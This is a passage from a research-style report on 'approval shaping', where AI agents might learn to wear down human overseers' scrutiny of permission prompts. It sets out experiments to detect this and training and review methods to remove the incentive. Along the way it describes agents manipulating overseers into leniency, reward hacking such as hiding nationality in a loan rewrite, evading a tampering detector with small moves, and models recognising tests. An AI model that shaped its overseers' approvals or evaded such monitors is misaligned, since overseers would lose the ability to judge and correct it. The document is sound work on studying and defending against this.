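The null result for professionals assessing callers, together with Ancker and colleagues' failure to find an effect of workload, makes tiredness a less obvious explanation for the decline among Anthropic's testers. The repetition itself, or what the testers learned from a series of harmless prompts, may matter more. But one null result does not show that a developer is as careful at the hundredth prompt as at the first, especially since assessing callers is the professionals' main task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else.

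### Drift without an optimizing agent

Approval depends on history, so the first condition for approval shaping is well supported. The evidence comes from different professions and kinds of request, and in the asylum, loan and baseball records the effect was unrelated to the merits of the case. The direction of the effect is less certain, since repetition can make people more lenient or, as with the judges, more inclined to decide the next case the opposite way.

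None of this required an agent trying to gain approval. License agreements and vaccination reminders follow fixed rules, yet people appear to have learned to click past them. Coding software can have the same effect. Some tools run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and offer to run a command outside it whenever the restrictions make the command fail. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, these repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely. The offers follow a rule written by the software's designers, so users would see the same prompts whether or not anyone trained the agent on approvals.

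The records from coding agents do not show that an agent caused the drift to gain approval either. *Habituation at the Gate* measured what reviewers did, but not whether the agents' developers used those reviews in training or whether the agents changed the order or number of their pull requests. Anthropic reports that 11% of the times Claude Code stopped work to consult its user, it did so to get approval or confirmation before an action. The company also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but has not reported whether users become more willing to approve when Claude consults them more often.

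## Tests that would detect approval shaping

Experiments can distinguish approval shaping from earned trust, habituation and workload by planting test requests, changing the order of real ones, or changing how the agent learned to ask. Each of these four causes should produce a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Approval rate | Catch rate on seeded checks | Dependence on request order | Effect of the agent's credit horizon |
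|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Rises and falls with the measured quality of the work | Steady for serious requests, perhaps lower for trivial ones | Little | None between agents whose work is equally good |
| Habituation | Rises with the number of similar requests | Falls | Some, because long runs of similar requests dull attention | None, because people get used to either agent |
| Workload | Rises when prompts come quickly and drops when they slow down | Falls under pressure and recovers afterward | Little at a constant pace | None at the same pace |
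| Approval shaping | Rises after sequences the agent has learned to send | Usually falls | Often strong, with the agent's own order winning more approvals than a random one | More approval of identical later requests if training credited earlier requests with them |

A seeded check is a harmless test request that the experimenters place among real ones and that overseers should refuse. The catch rate is the share of these checks that overseers refuse.

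Approval shaping can work through habituation or workload, so a falling catch rate is consistent with three of the four rows, and only the credit horizon distinguishes approval shaping from the others.

### Measuring scrutiny with seeded checks

To run a check, the permission software replaces the text of a real prompt with a request that the overseer should clearly refuse, as in Anthropic's test with paid testers. It blocks the test command whatever the overseer answers, then lets the agent's original, harmless request go ahead.

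An overseer who refuses everything rejects every unsafe test request, so experimenters also need to measure how often overseers approve legitimate ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to review six unsafe and six legitimate requests each, using one of four interfaces. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the legitimate ones. If both rates rise over a session, people have become more lenient in general. If only the approval rate for unsafe requests rises, they have become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

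The difficulty of the checks also matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among the 34 who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. If the travel post came early and the phone call late, overseers would seem to become much less careful during the session, even if their habits had not changed. Each check should therefore appear early for some overseers and late for others.

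The phone call would also make a poor check because some people would welcome it. Yan deals with this by separating what the task authorized from what each participant preferred. A seeded check needs a request that practically nobody would want.

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, far more than a developer would normally see. The researchers expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. Frequent checks can also keep reviewers alert, which is useful in daily work but spoils the measurement, so it is better to spread the checks across many people, with only a few each.

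### How many checks an experiment needs

Suppose overseers catch 90% of checks after working with one agent and 80% after working with another. Experimenters usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if no difference exists. The number of checks needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

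where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 checks per group.

Smaller differences take many more checks to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% requires about 680 checks per group, whereas the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would require about 103.

These figures assume that every check goes to a different person. Several checks on the same person provide less information, because a careful person tends to catch most of them and a careless person tends to miss most. If each overseer gets m checks, and the correlation between the results of two checks on the same person is ρ, the total number of checks must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six checks each and a correlation of 0.1, the 196 checks become 294, spread over 49 overseers. If one prompt in 50 is a check,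 each overseer has to answer 300 prompts.

Hossain and colleagues used fewer checks, and their result was inconclusive. People using their new interface, which displayed the combined consequence of an agent's actions, approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 of 120 for people who saw the same facts as a chronological log. After adjusting for repeated decisions by the same people, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. By the formula above, detecting a difference of that size requires about 455 checks per group, even if every check goes to a different person.

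### Yoked overseers

An agent may adapt its requests to a particular overseer, for example by sending more small ones just after a refusal. A yoked control tests whether this adaptation matters.

The experimenters pair overseers and choose one of each pair at random to be the lead. The agent works with the lead and reacts to the lead's answers. The partner receives the same requests at the same moments, with the same results, regardless of how the partner answers. Both then face the same seeded checks. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes the same arrangement for educational games, where one learner gets help tailored to that learner's needs and a partner gets identical help, so a difference between the two learners reflects the tailoring and not the help itself.

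If the partner refuses a command that the lead approved, the session still has to continue as if the partner had said yes. The experimenters could handle this problem by telling partners that their review is a second opinion and that the lead's decision stands, but this might make partners feel less responsible.

A finding of no difference between leads and partners would also not rule out approval shaping. An agent that opens every session with the same three small requests makes both equally lenient. *Generative models of living development*, which discusses yoked comparisons for rats and their caretakers, notes that similar outcomes are expected if the events themselves cause them. The finding would not show whether training had taught the agent to send those events.

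Psychologists have also criticized yoked designs because differences between people can produce a systematic gap between the groups. Suppose half of all overseers learn quickly, with a learning rate of 0.5 in the model from the worked example, and half learn slowly, with a rate of 0.1. The agent sends small requests until the lead's habit strength h reaches at least 0.5, which takes one request for a quick learner and seven for a slow one. Leads finish with an average h of 0.51. Their randomly chosen partners average 0.53, because a quick learner who gets the seven requests meant for a slow one reaches 0.99. The partners would seem slightly more lenient even though the agent had tailored its requests to the leads.

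### The same requests in a different order

To test the effect of the order and timing of requests, experimenters can record the agent's sessions and replay them to new overseers. One group sees the requests as the agent sent them. Another sees the same requests in random order and at random times, with the seeded checks in the same positions. If the first group catches fewer checks, the agent's order and timing made overseers less likely to catch them.

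Some requests can't be reordered freely, because an agent has to write a script before it can ask to run it, and a refusal may change everything afterward. Yan used a fully scripted day, divided it into morning, afternoon and evening, and reordered requests only within each part, so that the unauthorized actions would not bunch at the end. This kept the day coherent, but it would not disrupt a strategy that used easy requests in the morning to prepare for risky ones in the evening. A test for approval shaping needs longer stretches of independent requests that can be put in any order.

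Shuffled requests may also attract attention because they seem odd. The experimenters should therefore shuffle the sessions of a second agent whose training gave no credit for later approvals. If shuffling raises the catch rate by the same amount for both agents, the oddness is probably the cause.

Randomizing the order of prompts would not reveal an agent that shapes approval through the number of prompts it sends. If it splits a job into thirty prompts where three would do, the overseer still sees all thirty after shuffling. To detect this, the test should also give some overseers a version with the commands combined into fewer prompts.

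### A new overseer for each request

An agent cannot build up a habit in someone it meets only once, so experimenters can show a whole session to one overseer and each request from that session to a different person. If the overseer is more likely to approve the fortieth request than someone who sees it alone, the previous 39 influenced the decision. If both are equally likely to approve it, the request is either reasonable or persuasive by itself.

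The new overseers should be as busy as the original one, or the comparison will mix the effects of habit and tiredness. Each can answer 40 prompts from 40 unrelated sessions. They also need enough background to judge the request. A neutral summary of the job is safer than the full log, because seeing 39 earlier approvals might encourage them to approve again.

Developers can also use this arrangement during training. When every request goes to a new person, small early requests cannot make anyone more lenient later, however long the training horizon is.

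### Copies with different credit horizons

The previous designs show whether a sequence of requests changes overseers. To show that training produced the sequence because of that effect, experimenters have to change the training.

Comparing two copies of the agent, one trained with credit for later approvals and one without, does not fully isolate approval shaping, because a longer credit horizon also teaches ordinary planning, such as asking to read a file because the next edit will depend on it. Experimenters can separate planning from approval shaping by running four versions of the training.

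| | Same overseer throughout | New overseer for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests get credit for later approvals | Planning and approval shaping can both pay | Only planning can pay |
| Requests get credit only for their own approval | Neither pays | Neither pays |

The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Make 20 copies of one model and assign five to each version at random.
2. Train all of them on the same jobs for the same number of updates. Reward each request for its approval and its immediate usefulness, but not for the finished job, because an agent that finishes more jobs with a lenient overseer would have a second reason to shape approval.
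3. Choose the final copies without comparing their approval rates, since Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed that such selection can bring a hidden incentive back.
4. Stop the training, assign new overseers to the copies at random, and let each overseer work with one copy throughout.
5. Compare the requests that the copies send, the quality of their work, and the overseers' answers to identical requests and seeded checks at the end.

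If approval shaping is occurring, the copies in the top-left cell will send different sequences from all the others, and their overseers will approve the final requests more readily even though the work is no better.

The number of training runs matters as much as the number of overseers, because two copies can come out differently by luck. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. With five runs in each cell, the probability that every run in the top-left cell would by chance use more small opening requests than every run in the top-right cell is therefore 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three runs in each cell, it would be 1 in 20.

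Training twenty copies on real people would be slow and expensive, so experimenters would probably train them on simulated overseers, as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary, and use people only for the final test. A negative result might then be due to a poor simulation.

### A cost that only later approvals repay

The decisive sign of approval shaping is that the agent accepts an immediate loss that benefits it only through later approvals, as when it uses slots for small requests in the worked example.

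Real requests are rarely so clear, because even a trivial one may provide information. To measure an early request's effect, experimenters can remove it and replay the rest of the session from the same starting point. Suppose an agent asks for permission to list the contents of a folder it has already listed. If removing the request makes no difference to the work but makes overseers approve fewer later requests, its only benefit was its effect on the overseers. Composer's clarifying questions would not count as approval shaping under this test, because they spared the agent a penalty immediately.

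Varying session length provides further evidence. In the worked example, an agent that meets a new overseer with three slots left expects 0.68 approvals if it starts with a small request and 0.60 if it sends only large ones. With two slots left, the figures are 0.34 and 0.40. An agent that weighed the immediate loss against later approvals would therefore start with a small request in the first case but not in the second, provided it knew how many slots remained. It would also have no reason to send small requests if the overseer's answers never depended on history.

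However, an agent may have learned a fixed routine and keep sending small opening requests even when they no longer help it. Its failure to adjust therefore doesn't rule out approval shaping, and evaluators still need to compare training versions to find out where the routine came from.

### The extinction test

Another test measures how long an overseer keeps approving requests that should be refused. Suppose an agent regularly asks to run a script that clears a folder of temporary files, and the overseer rightly approves. Later, the software starts showing the same request with a folder that contains the project's source code. It blocks every such command, so no files are deleted. The experimenters count how many of these requests the overseer approves before starting to refuse them. They then compare overseers who saw the agent's requests in their original order with overseers who saw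 them shuffled.

The count measures different things depending on what the overseer sees after approving. If the software shows the script finishing normally, approval seems as successful as ever, and the count measures attention. If the software reports missing files, the count measures how quickly the overseer learns from harm. The second version is closer to extinction in the laboratory, although approving still makes the prompt go away.

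When no harm is visible and the overseer has the same chance c of catching each request, the average number of approvals before the first refusal is (1 − c)/c. That is 0.11 for a catch rate of 90% and 0.25 for 80%, so the test is little use for careful overseers. At the rates Anthropic found among its testers, the average would be about 5 early in a session and 19 after 50 or more prompts. Some overseers may never refuse, so the experimenters need to set a limit, such as 30 requests, and use statistical methods that treat anyone who reaches it without refusing as having approved at least that many.

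Both groups need the same record of successes and failures beforehand, because people used to frequent failures take longer to notice a change. Even with equal records, the test shows only how persistent the approvals have become, not whether the agent's training favored that persistence.

### Auditing logs without an experiment

A company may want to look for approval shaping in records it already has. George and colleagues propose fitting one of their small networks to each user's choices, calculating the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flagging any user whose fixed point falls outside a reference range from normal users.

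The first problem is false alarms. If the reference range covers 95% of normal users, the audit flags the other 5% by design. Suppose a company has 10,000 overseers, an agent has shaped the approvals of 100 of them, and the audit detects 80 of those. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. A flag shows only that a person's choices are unusual, which could be due to earned trust or habituation. If everyone uses the same agent, there may be no unaffected people to base a reference range on.

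Many overseers also vary their answers too little. *Habituation at the Gate* had to exclude 57 of its 400 reviewers from one analysis because 52 never approved and five always did. An auditor would worry about someone who approves every prompt, but could not tell from a record with no refusals what would have led to one.

The same study suggests a simpler audit that sends long runs of consecutive approvals to a second reviewer. This would also flag many developers who review carefully. If a developer is right to approve 97% of requests, and the bad ones turn up at random, a block of 50 requests has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of containing no refusals.

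*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks record how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals, whether the approval prompt shows the affected resource and the consequences, and how well reviewers do on a sample of cases. Banks would also periodically insert harmless but incorrect proposals and block them before they took effect. If the evidence showed that reviewers were approving proposals automatically, the bank could no longer say that a person approves every important action the agent takes, even if the agent's settings required that approval.

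None of the log measures is reliable alone. A reviewer may decide quickly because they are skilled, or reject little because the agent is good. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the new interface took a median of 33 seconds per decision, while those using the chronological log took 39 seconds and were no more accurate. But people with the ordinary prompt took only 16 seconds and made by far the most mistakes, so fast decisions are sometimes a warning sign. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need testing in practice, and list as an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

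Logs are better for choosing where to run an experiment than for deciding whether an agent is shaping its overseer's approvals. If an auditor finds that an agent sends more trivial requests just after a refusal, the auditor could release some of the agent's later requests at random times and see whether approvals change.

### Agents that suspect a test

Test requests must resemble real ones, because a model may consider whether it is being evaluated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

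Seeded checks can be hidden from the agent because the software changes only what the overseer sees. The agent is more likely to recognize tests of its own choices, and it might ask for permission more carefully in an artificial project than in real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could tell evaluation scenarios from real deployment. Experimenters could give a model a mixture of test sessions and real ones and ask it to sort them. If it did much better than chance, the test sessions would need to be more realistic.

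### Consent and harm

These experiments check whether an agent can make people careless, and they work badly if participants know which requests are tests. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that some requests will be tests, without saying which, and to explain everything afterward. This would let them refuse to take part or later withdraw their results.

Hossain and colleagues obtained informed consent, as did Yan, whose simulated assistant had no access to real accounts. Yan's study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. The risk in an 11-minute simulation was small, but an experiment that spent weeks making professional reviewers less careful would need independent review much more, because the reviewers might take the habit back to their jobs. Experimenters should show participants the checks they missed and test them again after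 they return to ordinary work, since the laboratory studies of renewal suggest that caution learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

A manager might also use missed checks to discipline employees. Hsu and colleagues call for labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. Reporting only group averages would remove much of the danger, and comparing agents does not require individual scores. Fear of punishment could also ruin the measurement, because reviewers might start refusing anything unfamiliar.

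The copies trained to value later approvals need the most care, because the experiment gives them an incentive to manipulate people. They should work only with participants who have consented to that risk, on a closed system with no real accounts or internet access. Otherwise, the experiment could hurt people outside it who never consented. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

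## Training methods that remove the incentive

Developers can change the reward to discourage approval shaping only after they notice it, as Cursor did when Composer asked questions to put off risky edits. Researchers have also proposed training methods that give an agent less, or nothing, to gain from making its overseer more lenient, even if nobody detects the attempt. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulations and small games, so predictions of how well they would work with permission prompts rest partly on argument.

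### What myopic training leaves in place

The simplest of these methods is myopic training, which credits each request only with its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues define an agent as having a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has control incentives over every later state and reward, while a myopic agent has them only over the current step.

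This protection depends on what counts as a step. If developers treat a whole job as one step and base its reward on the user's verdict at the end, an agent with γ = 0 still gets credit for the combined effect of all thirty prompts. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

An action can also influence the feedback it receives. If a user rates an edit an hour after the agent made it, anything the agent did in that hour, such as sending twenty progress reports, can affect the rating. Permission prompts are safer because the overseer answers before the command runs. The command's effects cannot influence the answer, although the wording of the request still can. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar arrangement and call it impractical as a general training method, but a coding agent has to wait for permission anyway.

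Finally, myopic training does not stop an outer loop from selecting versions of an agent that have made their users lenient.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. The overseer scores how good an action seems overall, including its likely consequences, and training is myopic.

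1. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next action.
2. The software draws one action from these probabilities, and the agent carries it out.
3. The software independently draws another action from the same probabilities and asks the overseer to judge it.
4. Training adjusts the policy using only the action that the overseer judged.

For example, an agent might choose between sending a plain request and sending a burst of reminders. An unaffected overseer would score the request 0.6 and the burst 0.4, but a burst wears the overseer down and adds 0.3 to the next score they give. If the overseer judges the action the agent has just taken, the burst scores 0.7, which is higher than the request. Under decoupled approval, the overseer judges an action chosen independently of the one taken. If the agent takes each action half the time, the bursts raise the average score of both actions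 by 0.15, to 0.75 for the request and 0.55 for the burst, so the request still scores 0.2 higher.

The general proof is short. Let a be the action taken, k the action judged, δ(k) the score an unaffected overseer would give, and c the shift caused by a. A policy gradient method changes the policy in proportion to the observed score, δ(k) + c, multiplied by ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more probable. Because a and k are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

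E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is Σ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The shift therefore cancels, and the average update is the same as if the overseer had been unaffected.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collected apples. The software stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the agent's feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

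| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary rewards with myopic approval. Agents trained with myopic approval threw a block when they came across one on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further half to two-thirds, and the agents collected no fewer apples than with ordinary approval.

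The researchers also tried penalizing tampering directly. They trained a detector that caught every instance of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Penalizing visible signs of approval shaping, such as many trivial requests, might similarly teach an agent to shape approval in less visible ways.

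These results are averages over only two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a neural network that was already good at the task. The agent could change the recorded score but not the network's judgment, whereas a human overseer's judgment can change.

### When habit favors risky requests

The proof assumes that the agent's behavior shifts the scores of all possible actions equally. Suppose an unaffected overseer would give a sound action 0.6 and a risky one 0.2. If habit adds 0.3 to both, the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, and the sound action still ranks higher. If habit adds 0.1 to the sound action and 0.6 to the risky one, the scores become 0.7 and 0.8, and training makes the risky action more common even though the software sampled the actions independently.

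Approval is unlikely to rise equally for harmless and dangerous commands, because an overseer who already approves nearly all harmless ones has little room to approve more. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 or more prompts, a rise of 12 percentage points. If they approved harmless commands 97% of the time, as Claude Code users do, that rate could rise by at most 3 points. The gap between harmless and dangerous commands would then shrink from 14 points to 5 or less. Harmless commands would still be approved more often, but the agent would have a much weaker reason to prefer them.

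The ranking flips only if the overseer's habits make them strongly favor risky requests. This could happen if the risky option is also more convenient. An overseer who no longer checks for danger might prefer a script that finishes the job at once to a safer series of steps.

Even then, the agent would be learning to take advantage of a lenient overseer, which is different from learning to make the overseer lenient. Under decoupled approval, a habit helps reinforce the requests that formed it only if it makes the overseer more likely to approve that same kind of request. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own approval self-aggrandizing, and acknowledge that these actions break the assumption behind the proof. They suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely chooses them, since the action taken and the action judged would then seldom be the same. This offers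 little reassurance about a coding agent, which sends small requests all the time. If small requests make overseers more tolerant of small requests, decoupling would not fully remove the incentive to send them.

Decoupling would also give overseers more work. Besides answering the ordinary permission prompts, they would have to judge actions that the agent will not take, without seeing what those actions would lead to. The extra prompts could make overseers less careful.

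### Rotating agents among overseers

Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping for cases where an outer loop selects among agents. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward in one copy for a later benefit, it has moved on before the benefit arrives, and the next learner in that copy receives it.

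In the worked example, a company could pick a version of its agent at random for each of the ten slots. A version that uses the first slot for a small request gives up an expected 0.2 approvals. The request raises the chance of approval in each of the other nine slots from 0.20 to 0.34, for a total expected gain of 1.26 approvals, but every version is equally likely to get those slots and benefit. The version that made the request therefore ends up an expected 0.2 approvals behind the others, so the company has no reason to select it.

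Rotation largely worked in the unit tests, but learners still cooperated with their future selves up to 20% of the time when the population was small and selection was very frequent.

Rotation failed in the simulated news recommender, and a later study of the same simulation suggests why. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) found that rotating environments slowed learning at first, so users' interests also drifted more slowly, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Accurate recommenders keep showing people the same topics, and people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so their interests drift more.

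Permission prompts could have the same problem. If any long run of harmless requests makes overseers careless, a better agent will make them careless faster, even if its training doesn't reward that. Rotation also requires separate environments. A developer who gets used to approving one version's requests may carry the habit over to the next version, so the version that created the habit must not be the one that benefits from it.

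### Scoring requests as if habits had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a more general solution. They call part of an environment delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate actions can easily harm it. Developers draw a graph of how the agent's actions lead to reward, mark the delicate part, and reward the agent only for effects that do not pass through it. In practice, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behavior.

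In one example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is marked as delicate, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way.

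An overseer's habit of approving could be marked as delicate too. In the worked example, opening with three small requests yields 3.79 expected approvals, compared with 2.0 for sending only large ones. If training calculates the reward as if the habit h had stayed at 0, each large request is worth 0.2 whatever came before it. Opening with three small requests then yields a total of only 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is less than 2.0, so the agent no longer has an incentive to send them.

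The ice cream example also shows a limit. An agent could still take advantage of an overseer whom the software's own prompts had made careless, if training treated that carelessness as part of the starting point.

In the news recommender, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore stress that removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning ordinary behavior is unlikely to damage it. The evidence on code review and medical alerts gives little reason to think an overseer's attention is stable.

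The method also requires an estimate of what the overseer would have said with a different history. A simulation can provide this estimate directly, but experiments generally cannot measure such effects over several steps without further assumptions. For permission prompts, developers could train the agent on answers from new overseers, as in the test that gives each request to a different person.

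New overseers would lack any knowledge the regular overseer had gained from the agent and any trust the agent had earned. Carroll and colleagues similarly criticize objectives based on how a person would have changed without the AI system, because these ignore any improvement the system brings about. An overseer who has learned from an agent's explanations to recognize a safe database change would be right to approve such changes more often, but the agent would get no credit for that improvement.

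### Penalizing the change

A penalty leaves the effect of a person's changed preferences in the reward but adds a term to offset it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for engagement as judged by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A system that changes people's tastes to suit its recommendations does well on the first measure but badly on the other two.

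In a simulation, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, while the sum of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized system was trained to increase that sum, so the rise was expected. The more useful result is that the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users, without access to the simulated users' true preferences. In that case, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The prediction model overestimated the unpenalized system's sum at 7.17 but still ranked the two systems correctly.

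In the worked example, this approach weakens the incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose the agent's reward is the number of approvals it gets plus the number it would have got from an overseer whose habit had stayed at 0. The agent then does best by opening with two small requests, which earns it 3.62 + 1.6 = 5.22, compared with 4.0 for opening with none. It stops sending small requests only if the second term counts more than five times as much as the first, which would mean almost ignoring what the actual overseer says.

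Developers also have to decide which changes are safe. The 2022 study treats any change outside its short list of safe ones as suspect, so its method can penalize a harmless or helpful system. Its simulated users were designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. The study also assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The equivalent for overseers would be a rule for how attention and trust lead to approvals, which nobody has yet measured.

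### Letting the overseer look ahead

A purely myopic agent is credited only with immediate results, so it would have no reason to take the many useful steps that help only later, such as reading a file before editing it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) addresses this by adding the overseer's judgment of how much an action will help later to the action's immediate reward. An overseer can see that reading the file is sensible and reward it, but would see no benefit in the agent asking to list the same folder three times.

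Farquhar and colleagues tested this on language models in two tasks, each with two steps. In the first task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

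In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

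Both tasks resemble approval shaping because an early step makes it easier for a later one to earn reward. MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect it, but the early step influenced a set of tests or a model's later decision rather than a person's habits.

The method depends on how the overseer forms the judgment. In another version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result obtained when a fixed copy of the decision model finished the job. The agent soon learned to pass nationality on to the fixed model, and the reward hacking returned. The same problem could arise if a company trained an approval model on old sessions to predict which requests lead to a finished job. If small requests had made later approvals easier, the model would learn that small requests are useful, and myopic training would reward them immediately. To avoid this, the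 approval model has to judge whether a request makes sense rather than whether similar requests were followed by success.

Tests of these methods on current language-model agents are hard to find. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reuses a simple grid game from the original work, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original researchers' data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model, as a company would probably have to. The best version never blocked the camera either, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

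This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The best version was trained for 1,536 steps, about 30 games of the maximum length, whereas the original experiments used around a million steps. With so little training, the agent had barely learned to play and had little chance to learn to cheat. Part of the learned model was also trained specifically to recognize cheating, an advantage that a real overseer would lack.

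### Whether the agent stays useful

The main objection to these methods is that much of an agent's value comes from its foresight. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is "Move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how sensible they looked would have marked it down. In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and thought closer monitoring would be enough for them.

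The loss may be smaller for permission prompts than for Go, because most of a coding agent's useful preparation, such as reading files or running tests before a change, makes sense to an experienced developer. The overseer's foresight can also be imperfect. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid game, an agent with a somewhat longer horizon still did the task well without blocking the camera.

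A compromise is therefore to count rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignore everything after that. The right number depends on how quickly overseers change. In the worked example, shaping already benefits an agent that gets credit for three slots. At the much slower rate estimated from Anthropic's testers, the agent would need credit for about 66 slots to benefit, even for Claude Code's plans. An agent credited with its next 20 requests could plan an edit and its tests but would gain nothing from shaping. That rate is a rough estimate, though, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that incentives become harder to predict once the horizon is longer than one step.

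MONA relies on the overseer for foresight, which makes the overseer's attention more important. Training still rewards the agent for persuasion within a single request, and it will also reward risky requests if the overseer has become careless for other reasons. The approvals used for training should therefore come from people who still read what they approve.

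## Review procedures that limit the agent's influence

Only the company that trains an agent can change its rewards, but the companies that use the agent can change how its requests reach the overseer. They can set rules so that the agent no longer chooses when requests arrive, in what order or groups, or who answers them. No study appears to have tested such rules on an agent trained on approvals, so the case for them rests on the worked example and on research into how people handle warnings, permissions and rare dangers.

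### Holding requests in a queue

An agent that sends each request straight to its overseer also chooses when it arrives. If software instead queues the requests and releases them every hour, the agent can't time one to reach a developer in the last minutes before a deadline. It could still learn that reviewers are most lenient with the last batch of the day and hold a risky request until then, unless the software assigns requests to batches at random.

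Queues delay the agent's work. With hourly windows, a request waits half an hour on average, and a job that needs six approvals one after another takes at least five hours. People also seem to dislike waiting until the end to check an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early mistake can force the agent to start again. Queues therefore suit actions that can wait, such as publishing a package, better than commands in the middle of a job.

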